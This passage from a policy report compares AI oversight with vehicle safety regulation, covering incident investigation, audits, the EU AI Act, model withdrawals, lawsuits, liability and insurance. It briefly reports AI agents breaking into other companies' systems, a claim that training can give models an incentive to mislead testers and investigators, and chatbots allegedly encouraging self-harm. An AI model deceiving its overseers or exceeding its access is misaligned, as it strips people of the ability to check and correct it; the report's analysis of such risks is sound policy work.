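Matias and Zhang also point out that there are no agreed standards for AI incidents, and that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Their proposals would improve coverage, but regulators would still need figures on how much AI is used to calculate a harm rate.

### Independent investigation

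The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, can demand records after a serious crash and publish what it finds. It already investigates automated vehicles. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the NTSB blamed the distracted safety driver, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and the state's weak oversight. In January 2026 it began investigating why Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin.

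No public body has the job of investigating accidents involving chatbots or agents. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in comes closest, but METR is a private organisation and can't compel a company to hand over records. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but is not an accident investigator. Companies mostly investigate themselves, with mixed results. For example, Anthropic published unflattering findings about its own models' break-ins but had to correct its first account.

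Investigators of AI also face a problem that crash investigators don't. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the leading AI companies. Auditors would use confidential information to check the companies' safety claims. They would look for harms from mass use, such as addiction and self-harm, as well as for hacking and theft. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible. Audits go out of date within weeks as products change, so the paper recommends continuous monitoring between them.

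An auditor who depends on a company's fees may be reluctant to criticise it, so Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to supervise the auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could benefit from the proposal. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the paper describes how audits should work without providing evidence that they reduce harm.

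Aviation is the usual example of what outside scrutiny can achieve. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, report that a passenger in the US or Canada in 1959 faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure. The recent figure for the US and EU is about 1 in 29 million. They credit regulation, but aircraft and pilot training also improved a great deal, and these figures don't measure how much investigators contributed.

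### Standards for everyday uses

The EU's AI Act has the closest equivalent to vehicle standards. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, lending and decisions about welfare benefits, and requires suppliers to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027. AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

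The delay could have lasting effects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if their suppliers substantially modify them afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If European use grew as fast as American business use, at 49% a year, it would rise by about 70% during the 16-month delay, and many of the new systems could be exempt.

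The first American vehicle standards also applied only to new cars, but old cars eventually wore out, unlike old screening models. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to change those models much. However, suppliers update most AI products often, so some exemptions may not last long.

The Act's scope is wide but has odd gaps. It treats systems that grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, so it would cover a model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal. It probably wouldn't cover Robodebt, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people.

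Some European rules already apply. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to disclose that they are not human, and people who publish deepfakes must label them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* dates the ban on "nudification" apps and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material to 2 December.

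The ban covers systems built to create such images and systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent their creation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second rule works like a vehicle design standard, because a general image generator can be illegal even if its maker never intended misuse. The ban is a few days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. It will be hard to enforce against people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

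California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI, have a procedure for users who mention suicide and follow extra rules for children. From July 2027 they must also tell the state how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be useful, but a rise could mean either more people in danger or better detection.

Researchers will find it hard to measure what this law achieves. They were able to evaluate seat-belt laws by comparing states that had passed them with states that had not. But an AI company may respond to one state's law by changing its product everywhere, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

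The United States still has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. In July 2026 the government was working on one, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with their cars' "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

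China already regulates generative AI. In November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. How much this will reduce harm from everyday use depends on what the law requires and how officials enforce it.

### Can a regulator withdraw a deployed model?

Regulators can sometimes force a company to withdraw a model, but often under laws written for other purposes. This power is clearest for cars, because NHTSA treats automated-driving software as vehicle equipment and can require a company to fix a defect or take the vehicles off the road. The fix is usually a software update, which is fast but may not work. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because of the school-bus problem, after the local school district had reported further violations following an earlier update.

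Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and national authorities can do the same for AI systems that pose a risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service in serious cases. Enforcing privacy law can also interrupt a service. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks.

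The United States showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model out of use, although it had no law for recalling one. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

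The government was reportedly worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* reports that Anthropic, in reply, called the weakness narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The department lifted the controls after 18 days. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary on the terms, under which Anthropic would look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

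In a vehicle recall, the regulator publishes the defect and the remedy, but the government never published this order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to infer that it rested on export-control law. Other companies therefore couldn't learn from it what would make a model unsafe enough to withdraw. We also can't tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm. If other models had the same weakness, as Anthropic said, attackers could have used those instead.

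No regulator can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Lawfare gives this as a reason to prepare before the next crisis. It also reports that Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, wanted developers to prove that models were safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. That requirement would be stricter than the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

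### What the states allege against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The suits also cover the rogue agents that broke into other companies, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The cases therefore cover both everyday harm and frontier risk.

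The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It also asked for industry-wide rules. Fortune notes that all the alleged harms may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But the watchdog Common Sense Media found in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended.

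Before the eight states sued, Kentucky had sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI, and Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Florida's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). None of these allegations is proof of harm, and courts may take years to decide them.

Lawsuits can change products before any verdict. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies had already changed their practices to prepare for investigations.

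It is harder to show that liability has made chatbots safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of bad responses to ChatGPT users in crisis fell sharply in August 2025 and again in October. The first fall followed OpenAI's release of a new default model. About three weeks after the release, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself filed the best-known suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*. The suit can't have caused the first fall, although OpenAI may already have been worried about being sued. It may have contributed to the second, smaller fall.

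### Negligence or strict liability?

Under *negligence*, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Product liability is in between, because the victim must usually show that the product was defective.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the best main rule for general-purpose models. One reason is that a developer can't charge for all the good its model does. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 million, give other people $200 million of benefits they don't pay for, and cause $80 million of harm despite reasonable care. A strictly liable developer would lose $30 million by releasing it, so it would withhold a model whose benefits exceed its harms by $170 million. Under negligence, the developer wouldn't be liable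 for that harm, so it would release the model.

Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when courts can't tell what a careful developer would have done. If $5 million of extra testing would prevent $20 million of harm, a strictly liable developer would pay for it. A developer facing only negligence claims might not, because no judge or jury would know that the testing was possible.

Ramakrishnan wants to reduce this problem by borrowing a rule from product liability. If the brakes of a new car fail, a jury can sometimes infer a defect without knowing which part was faulty. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, if a model did something that would be a crime for a person, the victim could go to a jury without first identifying the developer's mistake. Ramakrishnan would also let more people claim compensation for financial and emotional harm, which negligence law often excludes.

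The EU has moved towards strict liability. Its revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims must still show a defect, but courts can presume one when the technology makes it too hard to prove.

Neither rule works well for very large or very small losses. A company with $50 billion can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. If it had a 1% chance of causing one each year, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, but its expected payments would be only $500 million. Few people will sue over a five-dollar loss, and a rejected tenant may not know there is anyone to sue. Class actions and suits by states can combine small claims, but only after someone has noticed the pattern.

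Liability can also discourage research into risks, since a company's own tests may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that lawsuits can't replace regulation that makes developers investigate risks before release.

### Can insurers reward safer AI?

Insurance could reduce harm if insurers charged careful companies less, but insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion can leave a victim with a claim against a business that can't pay. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks.

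To set fair discounts, insurers have to know which precautions reduce claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms with ordinary safeguards, of which 1% make a claim each year, and 1,000 with better safeguards, of which 0.5% do. It would see about ten claims a year from the first group and five from the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It would need nearly five years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. By then the firms would probably be using different AI models.

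Insurers could rely on tests of AI systems while they wait for claims, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did by crash-testing new cars. But the institute could later check its ratings against death records, and nobody has comparable records for most uses of AI. Robotaxis are an exception, because Swiss Re could compare Waymo's injury claims with those of human drivers over millions of miles.

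Shared faults are also a problem for insurers. One flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and premiums based on years with few claims would be too low to cover them.

### Licences, training and age limits

Nobody needs a licence to use a chatbot, and a general licence would be hard to justify when most uses are harmless. Partial substitutes exist for some users. The EU's AI literacy requirements, which took effect in February 2025, were aimed at staff of organisations that supply or use AI, not private individuals. Some services have separate rules for teenagers, much as many places restrict new drivers.

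Professional discipline is probably the closest thing to a driving licence for AI users. Doctors and lawyers can lose their right to practise if they rely carelessly on AI. Judges have fined lawyers since 2023 for citing cases that a chatbot invented, but other lawyers have kept doing it. Far more lawyers now use AI, though, and there might have been even more invented cases without the fines.

For robotaxis, a company's operating permit takes the place of the driver's licence. California's suspension of Cruise's permits in 2023 stopped the company from running driverless taxis in the state. This prevented further crashes by those cars, although their would-be passengers had to travel some other way. No regulator can similarly stop a careless person from using a chatbot.

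### The seat-belt lesson

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses seat belts to argue that safety rules need not hold back a technology. The governor of California asked for the report after vetoing an AI safety bill. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but 65% of Americans in a 1984 poll still opposed laws requiring people to wear one. Belts saved many lives without making cars unaffordable or preventing people from getting where they wanted to go.

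A seat belt never prevents a driver from making a legitimate journey, and some AI safeguards are similar. A chatbot that responds better to suicidal users is just as useful for everyone else. The comparison works less well for refusals. A model that won't discuss software flaws may stop a criminal, but it also stops an engineer who is trying to fix them.

In the United States, requiring seat belts in cars achieved little until other laws made people wear them. An AI safeguard could fail in the same way if users can switch it off or a company buying the model can remove it. Rules for developers may therefore need matching rules for the businesses and people who use their models, a lesson the California report doesn't draw.

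Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails in three ways. AI changes much faster than cars did, so society can't spend decades debating it. Governments can regulate the cars within their borders more easily than software that crosses those borders. And people can greatly reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

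Cars and AI differ less than they seem to in whether people can opt out. Pedestrians couldn't opt out of the risk from cars, and seat belts didn't protect them. Many AI users can protect themselves by checking an answer before acting on it, but bystanders, such as rejected job applicants, depend almost entirely on what others do.

The report recommends collecting reports of harm after release and passing them to the regulators who already oversee each field. California's frontier law, passed a few months later, adopted a version of this limited to critical incidents. A broader system would also help with the difference in speed. Eguiluz and colleagues describe the *Collingridge dilemma*: a technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, but hard to change once the harm is obvious. They present the AI Act as a way to act early and adapt later. But the EU has since postponed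 the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, while companies keep building those systems into their work.
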